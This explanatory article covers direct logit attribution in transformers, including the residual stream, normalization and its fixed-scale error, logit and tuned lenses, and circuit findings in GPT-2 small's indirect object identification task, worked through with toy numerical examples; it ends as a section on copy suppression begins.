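# Direct logit attribution and privileged bases in the transformer residual stream

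## How a transformer adds up its output

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's outputs from its weights and internal values. Direct logit attribution, one of its simplest measurements, divides the score of a possible next token among the parts of the model that contributed to it. The term "privileged basis" comes from a related question, whether it makes sense to study the individual numbers inside the model one at a time.

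Both topics rest on the fact that a transformer adds together the outputs of its parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this in the form that most later work uses, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They analysed models of at most two layers, and in their main text they left out several pieces of a real transformer, including its MLP layers and normalization steps. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations with those pieces included.

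### Vectors, axes and rotations

A vector is a list of numbers. One can draw a vector of two numbers as an arrow on squared paper. The vector (3, 4) is an arrow that runs three squares to the right and four squares up, and its length is 5. The numbers 3 and 4 are its coordinates, and the horizontal and vertical axes form a basis. A direction is a vector of length 1, so the direction of (3, 4) is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 12 + 12 = 24. The dot product of a vector with a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction. For (3, 4) and its own direction, (0.6, 0.8), it is 5, the vector's full length.

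If we lay a transparent grid over the paper and turn it until one axis runs along the first arrow, the arrows stay where they are, but their coordinates become (5, 0) and (4.8, −1.4). Both lengths are still 5 and the dot product is still 24. This change of axes is a rotation, which mathematicians write as an orthogonal matrix. It changes the coordinates but preserves lengths, angles and dot products. The same rules hold for the vectors in a language model, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

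### The residual stream

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because interpretability researchers have used it so often. It has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, and vectors of 768 coordinates (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). The model is decoder-only, so the computation at each token position can use only that position and earlier ones.

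At each position, the model looks up the token's vector in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one learned vector of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. It then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at each position. Many newer models leave out the position vector and encode position inside the attention heads instead.

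Each of the 12 layers then updates the stream twice. An attention layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it to the stream, and then an MLP layer does the same. Each step replaces x with x + F(x), where F is the function that the attention or MLP layer computes. No step overwrites the stream, so a later layer can remove something an earlier one added only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons do this.

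More recent models have the same basic structure on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, 64 heads per layer, a residual stream of 2,880 coordinates and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

### Attention heads

Attention heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. Without them the prediction after each word would depend on that word alone. A head computes its output at position i in these steps:

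1. At every position j up to and including i, it multiplies the stream by a value matrix W_V. In GPT-2 small this turns 768 numbers into 64, the value vector v_j.
2. It forms a weighted average of the value vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The weights A_ij are the attention pattern. They are never negative and they add up to 1.
3. It multiplies r_i by an output matrix W_O, which turns the 64 numbers back into 768, and the model adds the result to the stream at position i.

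The head computes these weights from dot products. It multiplies the stream at position i by one matrix to get a query vector, and the stream at each position j by another to get a key vector. A larger dot product between the query and a key gives that key's position a larger weight. If, at the end of "The capital of France is", a head puts weight 0.9 on "France" and 0.1 on "The", it adds 0.9 · W_O W_V x_France + 0.1 · W_O W_V x_The to the stream. The attention pattern determines which positions the information comes from, and the product W_O W_V determines which part of it the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two can be separated, because the head's output is a linear function of the streams it reads when the attention pattern is held fixed.

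Program code hides the fact that the heads of a layer are separate. For speed, it usually stacks the twelve short vectors r into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a single large output matrix. But one can cut that matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns, one block per head, and by the ordinary rules of matrix multiplication

W_O [r¹; r²; … ; r¹²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹².

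On the right-hand side, each of the twelve heads takes the same stream as input and adds its own vector of 768 numbers. No head uses the output of another head in the same layer. The two sides are exactly equal, so treating each head as a separate component involves no approximation.

### MLP layers and neurons

The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward layer") works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has coordinates, which makes 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron has a read vector k and a write vector v, both as long as the stream. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with k and passes the resulting number through a simple nonlinear function f. The outcome is the neuron's activation, and the neuron contributes v multiplied by that activation. Leaving out constant terms, the layer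 as a whole computes

MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x) v_i.

A common choice of f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Take a neuron with read vector (0.6, 0.8) and write vector (−1, 2). If the stream is (3, 4), the dot product is 5, the activation is 5, and the neuron adds (−5, 10). If the stream is (−3, −4), the dot product is −5, the activation is 0, and the neuron adds nothing. Without f, the layer would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix.

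Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating each neuron as a memory entry, whose read vector is a key that matches some pattern in the text and whose write vector is the value the model retrieves. They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They collected the training passages that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly sampled neurons, and graduate students looked for what the passages had in common. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. On an ordinary input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, so the layer's output was a sum of hundreds of scaled write vectors. In at least about 68% of cases, the token that this sum favoured most was not the token favoured most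 by any single neuron in the layer.

Neurons in current models are a little more complicated. The gpt-oss models use a gated form, in which each neuron has two read vectors and multiplies the two results after one of them has gone through a nonlinearity. They also split each MLP layer into separate networks called experts, with 128 in the larger model. For each token, a small router picks four experts, and the layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The layer still adds a weighted sum of write vectors to the stream.

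### Normalization

The values in the residual stream can grow large as layers add to it, which makes training unstable. Modern transformers therefore rescale a copy of the stream before each attention layer and each MLP layer, and again after the last layer. Each layer computes its output from the rescaled copy and adds that output to the unscaled stream.

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. RMS normalization, or RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared coordinate. For the vector (3, 1, −1, 5), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so LayerNorm gives roughly (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34). The root mean square is 3, so RMSNorm gives roughly (1, 0.33, −0.33, 1.67). Both methods then multiply each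 coordinate by its own learned multiplier, called the gain, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned constant as well.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, on the hypothesis that LayerNorm's benefit comes mainly from rescaling and that subtracting the mean contributes little. In their experiments, models with RMSNorm performed about as well as those with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama 2 and gpt-oss use RMSNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) argues, however, that activations can vary more from layer to layer without the subtraction. It proposes a way to get LayerNorm's exact result as efficiently as RMSNorm wherever the normalization directly follows a linear layer.

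Some steps of normalization are harder to analyze than others. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation that removes the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The gain is also fixed after training, and one can multiply it into the next matrix. The division is harder because its divisor, the normalization scale, depends on the entire stream at that position, so every component that has added to the stream affects the scale.

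### From the sum to a prediction

After the last layer, the residual stream at a position is

x = embedding + Σ (outputs of all attention heads) + Σ (outputs of all MLP layers).

In GPT-2 small, the sum has one embedding term, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. That is 157 vectors of 768 numbers each, plus some bias vectors that are the same for every input. Each MLP output can be split further into contributions from its neurons. The equation is exact, but it only adds up the outputs and doesn't show how they depend on each other. The head outputs in layer 8 depend on what layers 1 to 7 add to the stream, so changing an early term will generally change many later ones.

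The model normalizes x a final time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalized stream with a token's row is that token's logit, or raw score. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token with a logit of 5 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as one with a logit of 3, and the same is true for logits of 105 and 103. Each logit splits into contributions in the same way as the stream does, because the dot product of a row with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products.

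Some recent models no longer keep to a single stream. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with "hyper-connections", which hold several residual streams side by side in a matrix X and update them by the rule

X_next = B X + C F(A X).

Here A blends the streams into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The model recomputes all three from each input. The entries of B are never negative, and each of its rows and columns adds up to 1, which keeps the signal from growing out of control. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified version with four streams. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) studies a different design, which replaces the plain sum with a mixture of earlier outputs whose weights the model learns to set.

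In such models the equation for x does not hold as written. The mixing weights are fixed for any one input, so x is still a weighted sum of component outputs, but the weights change from input to input and, under hyper-connections, depend on all the later layers. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) observe that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters. To make its streams comparable, they recorded the mixing matrices during a normal run and held them fixed while setting pairs of streams to zero. Restoring one stream of a pair undid between 58% and 84% of the damage on average, depending on which stream was restored, so the streams were not interchangeable. Nearly all research on attribution and on privileged bases has used single-stream models.

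In those models the final vector is a plain sum, so we can ask which of its terms produced a given prediction. We can also ask whether a single coordinate, such as the 300th of the 768, means anything, because the layers take dot products of the stream with learned vectors, and these stay the same if the stream and the learned vectors are rotated together.

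## Direct logit attribution: definition and calculation

In a single-stream model, a token's logit is the dot product of the token's unembedding vector with a sum of component outputs, so each component contributes a separate share of the logit, called its direct logit attribution (DLA). To calculate DLA, a researcher runs the model once as usual and records what each component adds to the stream at the position where the model predicts the next token. Outputs at earlier positions have no share of their own because they affect the prediction only through attention heads, so their effect is included in the heads' shares.

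### The formula

Let o_c be the vector that component c adds to the stream, x the sum of all these vectors, u_t the unembedding row of token t, and s the normalization scale, the number by which the final normalization divides x. If we leave out the other steps of normalization for the moment, the logit of t is

logit_t = u_t · x / s = Σ_c (u_t · o_c / s),

and the attribution of component c to token t is

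DLA_t(c) = u_t · o_c / s.

The model divides by s once, after every component has added its output, so the same s appears in every term. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model not to use a word can fail, applies this formula to attention and MLP layers and includes the learned gain. The terms for all the layers and the embedding add up to the word's final logit.

DLA is "direct" because it leaves out what later layers do with a component's output. Ignoring normalization, Wendler (2024) writes the logits in *Direct logit attribution* as W_U a + W_U R(a), where a is the output of one head and R(a) is what the later layers compute after receiving it. The head's DLA is W_U a. If a later layer amplifies or cancels the head's output, the change appears in that layer's attribution.

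In this worked example, a toy model processes the text "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Its residual stream has two coordinates, and its single layer has two attention heads and an MLP. At the last position, the embedding contributes (2, −1), head A adds (4, 2), head B adds (−1, −1) and the MLP adds (2, 1). The sum is (7, 1), and its root mean square is s = √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. The unembedding rows are (2, 1) for "Mary" and (1, −1) for "John", so head A's attribution to "Mary" is (2·4 + 1·2)/5 = 2.

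| Component | Output | To "Mary" | To "John" | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, −1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Head A | (4, 2) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Head B | (−1, −1) | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| MLP | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

### Logit differences

The embedding adds 0.6 to both logits, so it doesn't help the model choose between the names. Because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, a component could add a constant such as 3 to every token's logit without changing the prediction.

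Researchers therefore usually attribute the difference between two logits. As *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) shows, the term that all log-probabilities share cancels when we subtract one from another, which leaves

log(p_a / p_b) = logit_a − logit_b.

A component's attribution to the difference is (u_a − u_b) · o_c / s. In the example the difference direction is u_Mary − u_John = (1, 2), and head A contributes (4 + 4)/5 = 1.6. The four contributions add up to 1.8, so "Mary" is e^1.8, or about 6, times as probable as "John". Each contribution multiplies the odds by its exponential, which is about 5 for head A, 0.55 for head B and 2.2 for the MLP.

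A logit difference leaves out whatever the two tokens have in common. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) points out that in sentences like this one the model has to predict that the next word is a name as well as which name it is. A component that raises both names equally gets a score of zero, however much it helps to rule out other words. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) instead compares a token with the average over the whole vocabulary, replacing u_t with u_t − ū, where ū is the average of all unembedding rows. Constants added to every logit still cancel, and a component that favours names in general now gets a positive score for doing so. But the average gives equal weight to every token, including the thousands that have almost no chance of coming next.

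Contributions can be positive or negative, so how many components seem to matter depends on what we divide by. Head A supplies 1.6 of the net difference of 1.8, which is 89%. The absolute values of the contributions add up to 3.0, and head A's share of that total is 53%. Across 18 trained models, Oskin found that the contributions pushing away from the predicted token had a median size of seven times the net. A single prediction depended on 3,000 to 200,000 neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's value vector) when measured against the total of absolute values, but on dozens when measured against the net.

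### Gain, mean subtraction and biases

The formula so far includes only the division by s. Mean subtraction and the gain are fixed linear steps, so we can apply them to the unembedding rows in advance instead of to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues give the general derivation, which uses two identities.

The gain can be applied to u instead of x because u · (γ ⊙ x) = (γ ⊙ u) · x, where γ is the list of gains and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. Mean subtraction can also be applied to u instead of x. For example, take x = (3, 1, −1, 5), with mean 2, and u = (1, 0, 0, 3), with mean 1. Subtracting the mean from x gives (1, −1, −3, 3), whose dot product with u is 1 + 9 = 10. Subtracting the mean from u gives (0, −1, −1, 2), whose dot product with the original x is −1 + 1 + 10 = 10.

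We fold both steps into an unembedding row by multiplying the row by the gains and then subtracting the mean of the result. The formula for DLA then holds with the folded rows in place of u_t. For LayerNorm, s is the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, can do this folding when it loads a model.

Biases need separate terms. LayerNorm's learned constant β is added after the division by s, so it contributes u_t · β to the logit of t on every input, where u_t is the original unembedding row. The bias vectors of the attention and MLP layers are added to the residual stream, so they act like one more component with a constant output, and their contribution is divided by s like the others. If we leave out either kind of bias, the attributions no longer add up to the model's logit.

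### The fixed normalization scale

The division by the normalization scale s can't be folded into the weights, because s depends on the residual stream. DLA treats s as a constant, fixed at its value from the recorded run. Without that assumption, the terms would not sum to the logit.

Removing head A from the example makes the problem visible. If s stays at 5, the logit difference falls from 1.8 to 0.2, which is exactly head A's 1.6. But the stream without head A is (3, −1), and its root mean square is only about 2.24. The model would divide by this smaller number, so the difference would be 1/2.24, or 0.45, and the fall is only 1.35. The outputs that remain count for more once head A's large output no longer inflates the scale. We can remove each component in turn, leaving the other outputs as they were and recomputing the scale each time:

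| Component removed | DLA | New scale | Fall in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 3.81 | −0.56 |
| Head A | 1.6 | 2.24 | 1.35 |
| Head B | −0.6 | 5.83 | −0.26 |
| MLP | 0.8 | 3.54 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 1.8 | | 0.92 |

The falls add up to 0.92, about half of the original difference. The embedding has an attribution of zero, but removing it would raise the difference by 0.56, because the embedding increases the norm of the residual stream without favouring either name.

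A little algebra shows when the fixed scale is a good approximation. Let L be the logit or logit difference, a the component's attribution, and s′ the scale without that component. Removing the component lowers L by

L − (L − a) · s/s′.

This equals a when s′ = s. Otherwise it differs from a by (L − a)(1 − s/s′), so the error depends on how much the scale changes and how much the other components contribute to L. For the same change in scale, the error is therefore larger for a single large logit than for a small logit difference. Suppose a token's logit is 20 and we remove a head whose attribution to it is close to zero. If the scale shrinks by 1%, the logit still rises by about 0.2. Other tokens with similar logits rise by about the same amount, so most of this change cancels when we take the difference between two of them.

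Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They compared each attention head's DLA with its direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the gap averaged 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They used the single logit of the correct next token, so the error for logit differences could well be smaller. DLA still accounts exactly for the logit in the recorded run, but it can be far off as a prediction of what the final layer would do without a given head.

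The scale also affects comparisons between inputs. The same head output counts half as much in a run where s is 10 as in a run where s is 5. Chughtai and colleagues noticed that the scale varies between prompts, but they describe the changes as slight. The main exception is the first token of a text. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, residual vectors at this position are typically close to ten times as long as those at other positions.

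### Models without layer normalization

If s were the same for every input, DLA and the direct effect would be equal. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, turned GPT-2 small into a model with this property. Replacing all the normalization scales with fixed averages at once broke the model irreparably. Heimersheim therefore replaced them one after another while continuing to train the model, which gave it time to adjust. This took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one graphics processor.

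The resulting model reached a loss of 3.000 on held-out web text, compared with 2.966 for a copy that received the same extra training but kept its normalization. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so lower is better. On a second dataset the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would increase the loss by about the same amount.

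Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting models had a loss on web text 0.014 to 0.067 higher than copies that kept normalization and received the same extra training. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the error of DLA fell from 49% to 0.00%. It had to be zero because, with a fixed divisor, removing a vector changes the logit by exactly that vector's term. The extra training alone did not reduce the error, which was 58% in the copy that kept normalization.

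These models also behave differently from the originals. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions (how widely the model spreads its probability) fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the model became overconfident. Certain neurons that normally regulate confidence through the scale lost their effect. The largest model made such extreme predictions on a few sequences from one dataset that its average loss there rose to 130, although its median loss was only slightly worse than the original's. Heimersheim acknowledges that it is still unknown whether findings from a model without normalization carry over to the original.

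*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) repeated the removal on a model of GPT-2's size whose attention function, sparsemax, can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. Replacing all 25 normalization steps raised the loss by 0.0087. This figure probably understates the effect of the removal, because the model trained on another 1.3 billion tokens during the process and the comparison is with the model before that training. All of this evidence comes from small models with roughly GPT-2's design.

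### Splitting a head by source position

A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its attribution splits up in the same way. If we take the attention pattern as given, position j contributes

A_ij (u · W_O W_V x_j) / s,

where u is an unembedding row or a difference of two rows, and x_j is the normalized stream that the head reads at position j.

Suppose head A puts weight 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", and its matrices turn the streams at those positions into (5, 3) and (0, −2). The weighted sum is 0.8 · (5, 3) + 0.2 · (0, −2) = (4, 2), as before. With the difference direction (1, 2), the position of "Mary" contributes 0.8 · 11/5 = 1.76 and the position of "John" contributes 0.2 · (−4)/5 = −0.16, which sum to head A's contribution of 1.6. The head raises the logit of whichever name it attends to relative to the other, so its small amount of attention to "John" reduces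 the logit difference in favour of the correct answer.

Chughtai and colleagues developed this split to study how models complete factual statements such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They separately measured the contributions a head draws from the subject ("The Colosseum") and from the relation ("is in the country of"). They named a head after one source if its average contribution from that source was more than ten times that from the other, and called the remaining heads mixed. Ordinary attribution would give a mixed head a single number, hiding its two separate contributions.

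The split shows which position a head read from, but the information there may have come from another position. By the middle layers, earlier heads have moved information between positions, so the stream at "of" may contain a lot about the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues consider the method mostly reasonable for their short prompts but warn that it could mislead in longer texts.

Direct logit attribution can also guide changes to a model's behaviour. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study prompts in which the user's instruction conflicts with the system message's, which is supposed to take priority. For each head, they add up how much each instruction's tokens contribute to the logit of the reply's first word. Where the user's instruction contributes more, they scale up the head's value vectors for the system instruction and scale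 down those for the user's. On one benchmark, this raised how often Llama and Qwen models followed the system instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%.

Their formula ignores normalization. Omitting s does no harm when comparing two instructions in a single run, because s would divide both sums, but omitting the gain is riskier because it changes the unembedding direction. The improvement is also only indirect evidence for the attributions, because changing a value vector changes the input to every later layer.

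### Splitting an MLP by neuron

An MLP's attribution splits by neuron in the same way. A neuron with activation a_i and write vector v_i contributes a_i (u · v_i) / s. Suppose the toy model's MLP has three neurons with activations 2, 1 and 0.5 and write vectors (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 2). Their outputs are (2, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, 1), which sum to (2, 1). Their attributions to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" are 1.2, −0.6 and 0.2, which total 0.8.

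The same formula works for gated neurons and, with the router's weight as an extra factor, for experts. A neuron with a negative activation promotes the tokens that its write vector points away from, so reading the write vector alone would assign the neuron to the wrong tokens. Oskin found negative activations in nearly half of the components that carried a prediction in gated models.

### Path expansion and the weights-only version

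So far each attribution has needed a run of the model. In a small enough model we can do part of the calculation from the weights alone. Consider the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, with a single layer and no normalization. The stream that each head reads is simply the embedding of a token, if we leave out position. Writing W_OV for the product W_O W_V, we get

logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j,

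where t_j is a list with a 1 for the token at position j and 0 for every other token. Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the logits.

The term W_U W_E is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The matrix W_U W_OV W_E has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount that full attention to the column's token would add to the logit of the row's token.

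We can calculate this matrix for head A if the embeddings of "Mary" and "John" are (2, 1) and (2, −4) and W_OV turns (p, q) into (2p + q, p + q). The embeddings become (5, 3) and (0, −2), the same vectors as in the split by position. Before scaling, full attention to "Mary" adds 13 to the logit of "Mary" and 2 to that of "John", while full attention to "John" adds −2 to the logit of "Mary" and 2 to that of "John". With attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a scale of 5, the total for "Mary" is (0.8 · 13 − 0.2 · 2)/5 = 2, which matches the attribution in the first table. The four matrix entries are the same for any input, and only the attention weights and the scale depend on the text.

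For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers search it for large values or summarize it. They can also use it to find mistakes that are built into a head. In a one-layer model, the effect of attending to a token doesn't depend on which token the head attends from. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and therefore must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

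A second attention layer adds paths through pairs of heads, with matrices such as W_U W_OV² W_OV¹ W_E, where the superscripts mark the layer. With 12 heads in each layer, there is 1 direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair, or 169 in total. DLA groups these paths by their last component, so the attribution of a second-layer head combines its path from the embedding with its 12 paths through first-layer heads. MLP layers prevent this expansion because a neuron's nonlinear function acts on the whole sum at once and has no separate value for each path. In an ordinary transformer, DLA splits the final sum and takes each component's output as given.

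### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, an older method closely related to DLA, in 2020. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional prediction based on everything the model has added to the stream up to that point. Chughtai and colleagues describe DLA as an extension of the logit lens to individual components.

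In the toy model, the stream after the embedding is (2, −1), and the logit lens gives a logit difference of 0 between the names. After the attention layer, the stream is (5, 0), its scale is 3.54, and the difference is 1.41. After the MLP, the difference is 1.8. The MLP seems to add only 0.39 because the logit lens recomputes the scale at each step, but its DLA is 0.8. If we divided by the final scale of 5 throughout, the differences would be 0, 1.0 and 1.8, and each layer's increase would equal its DLA.

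The gain in the final normalization also matters for finding the top token at an intermediate layer, so it should not be left out. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports an apparent loss of readable information at layer 5 of T5, but applying the model's actual final normalization there improved token recovery by 21 percentage points. The division can be left out when the unembedding has no bias, because dividing by a positive number cannot change which token ranks highest, and in 3,328 comparisons it never did.

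The logit lens also assumes that the model represents information the same way at intermediate layers as at the final layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features may be represented differently from one layer to the next. The tuned lens corrects for this with a translator at each layer, which multiplies the stream by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant before the unembedding. According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, training brings the translator's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. The tuned lens therefore gives a good estimate of the final prediction, but it doesn't divide the final logit into parts, and its estimate can include the effects of computation that later layers have yet to do.

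DLA applies the final unembedding to early outputs too. An early head's output remains a term in the final sum even if later layers also use it, so its dot product with an unembedding row is part of the actual logit, not an estimate of what the model would predict at that stage. That part may be close to zero if the head mainly supplies information for later layers to process.

Neither logit-lens readings nor DLA divide up a probability. Between the two names, the toy model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.86. The MLP's contribution of 0.8 would raise this probability from 0.50 to 0.69 if counted first, but from 0.73 to 0.86 if counted last, so its share depends on the order. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) removes this ambiguity by following the order of the layers. By default, it reads the probability at successive layers, as the logit lens does, and credits each layer with the change since the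 previous reading. The changes always add up to the total, but a layer's credit depends on which other layers the researcher chose to read. Nguyen proposes using ablation to check whether the layers that receive the credit are the ones the prediction depends on.

### Normalized outputs and capped logits

DLA is simplest when the model leaves the residual stream unscaled until the end. The original 2017 transformer instead normalized the stream after each addition, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes. The division and gain in every later normalization would then rescale an early component's output before it reached the unembedding, and DLA would have to hold all of those scales fixed.

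Some newer models keep an unscaled stream but normalize each layer's output before adding it. Google's Gemma 2, from 2024, does so and also limits the size of its logits. In such a model the update is

x + g ⊙ F(x)/s_F,

where g is a learned gain and s_F is the scale of the layer's own output. The attribution of a whole layer needs no new formula, as long as o_c is the vector that the model actually adds. Splitting the layer into heads or neurons means holding s_F fixed as well, and s_F depends on all of them.

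If the toy model worked this way, with a gain of 1, its combined attention output of (3, 1) would have a scale of 2.24. Head A's part would be (4, 2)/2.24, and its dot product with the difference direction would be 3.58 before the final division. Without head B, the scale would be 3.16 and the dot product 2.53, even though head A computes the same vector in both cases. Each head's contribution would therefore depend on the other heads in its layer.

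A cap on the logits changes the last step. A common version replaces each logit z with c · tanh(z/c), which barely changes small values and keeps every result between −c and c. With c = 30, the toy model's logits of 3.0 and 1.2 barely change, and their difference falls from 1.8 to 1.79. If we first add 30 to both logits, the difference between the capped values is only about 0.68, so a constant that a component adds to every logit no longer cancels. Attributions computed on the uncapped logits still sum exactly to the uncapped logit difference, but that difference is no longer the logarithm of the probability ratio.

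## What direct logit attribution has found in trained models

The worked example about John and Mary comes from the indirect object identification task. A sentence names two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the receiver's name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which they believed was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end.

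### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates filled with common first names, places and objects. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

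They didn't pick out the important heads by attribution alone. They first used an intervention called path patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and again on a version with three unrelated names.
2. Take one head's output from the second run and substitute it into the first, holding every other head at its original output.
3. Recompute the later MLP layers and record the change in the logit difference.

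Step 3 recomputes the MLP layers, so the result includes the head's effect through later MLPs as well as its direct effect. Only a few heads made a large difference. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, which means these heads promote the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 oppose it, since replacing their outputs raised the logit difference.

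Attribution then helped explain what these heads do. For each prompt, the researchers took the dot product of a head's output with the unembedding row of each name and compared it with the head's attention to that name. They left out the normalization scale after finding that more complicated approximations gave similar results. In the three promoting heads, attention to a name and the dot product for that name had a correlation above 0.81. The researchers called these "name mover heads".

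As a further check, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. For the name movers, that name ranked among the top five tokens by logit over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two opposing heads showed the same pattern with the sign reversed, and they named these "negative name mover heads".

Attribution can't explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Wang and colleagues traced this to four heads in layers 7 and 8 by patching the inputs to the name movers' queries. These four heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Their own attributions don't reveal this effect because it works by changing where later heads attend. When the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with those from sentences where the two people's roles were swapped, the average logit difference went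 from 3.55 to −3.16, meaning the wrong name now had the higher logit.

The finished circuit has 26 heads. It kept 87% of the logit difference when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. The circuit also suggested a way to cause errors: if the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should make it fail more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%. But the circuit is incomplete. When the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference. Removing all three name movers from the full model lowered its logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

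Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium. Again only a few heads affected the logits directly, but some of them didn't attend to the two names, so the explanation does not carry over unchanged. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the original model for this task, partly because there was so much earlier work to compare with. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably on a stricter measure than whether the right name scores higher than the other one.

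A much simpler circuit can solve a simplified version of the task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences of three name tokens and two markers. A model with one layer and two heads reached perfect accuracy. The first head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the second head's output pointed mostly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect name's. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name's direction. The model saw all 60 possible sequences in every training batch, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well it would handle new names or sentences.

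### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads, which work against the right answer, might hedge the model's predictions and so limit the loss when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues looked for a fuller explanation in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web text.

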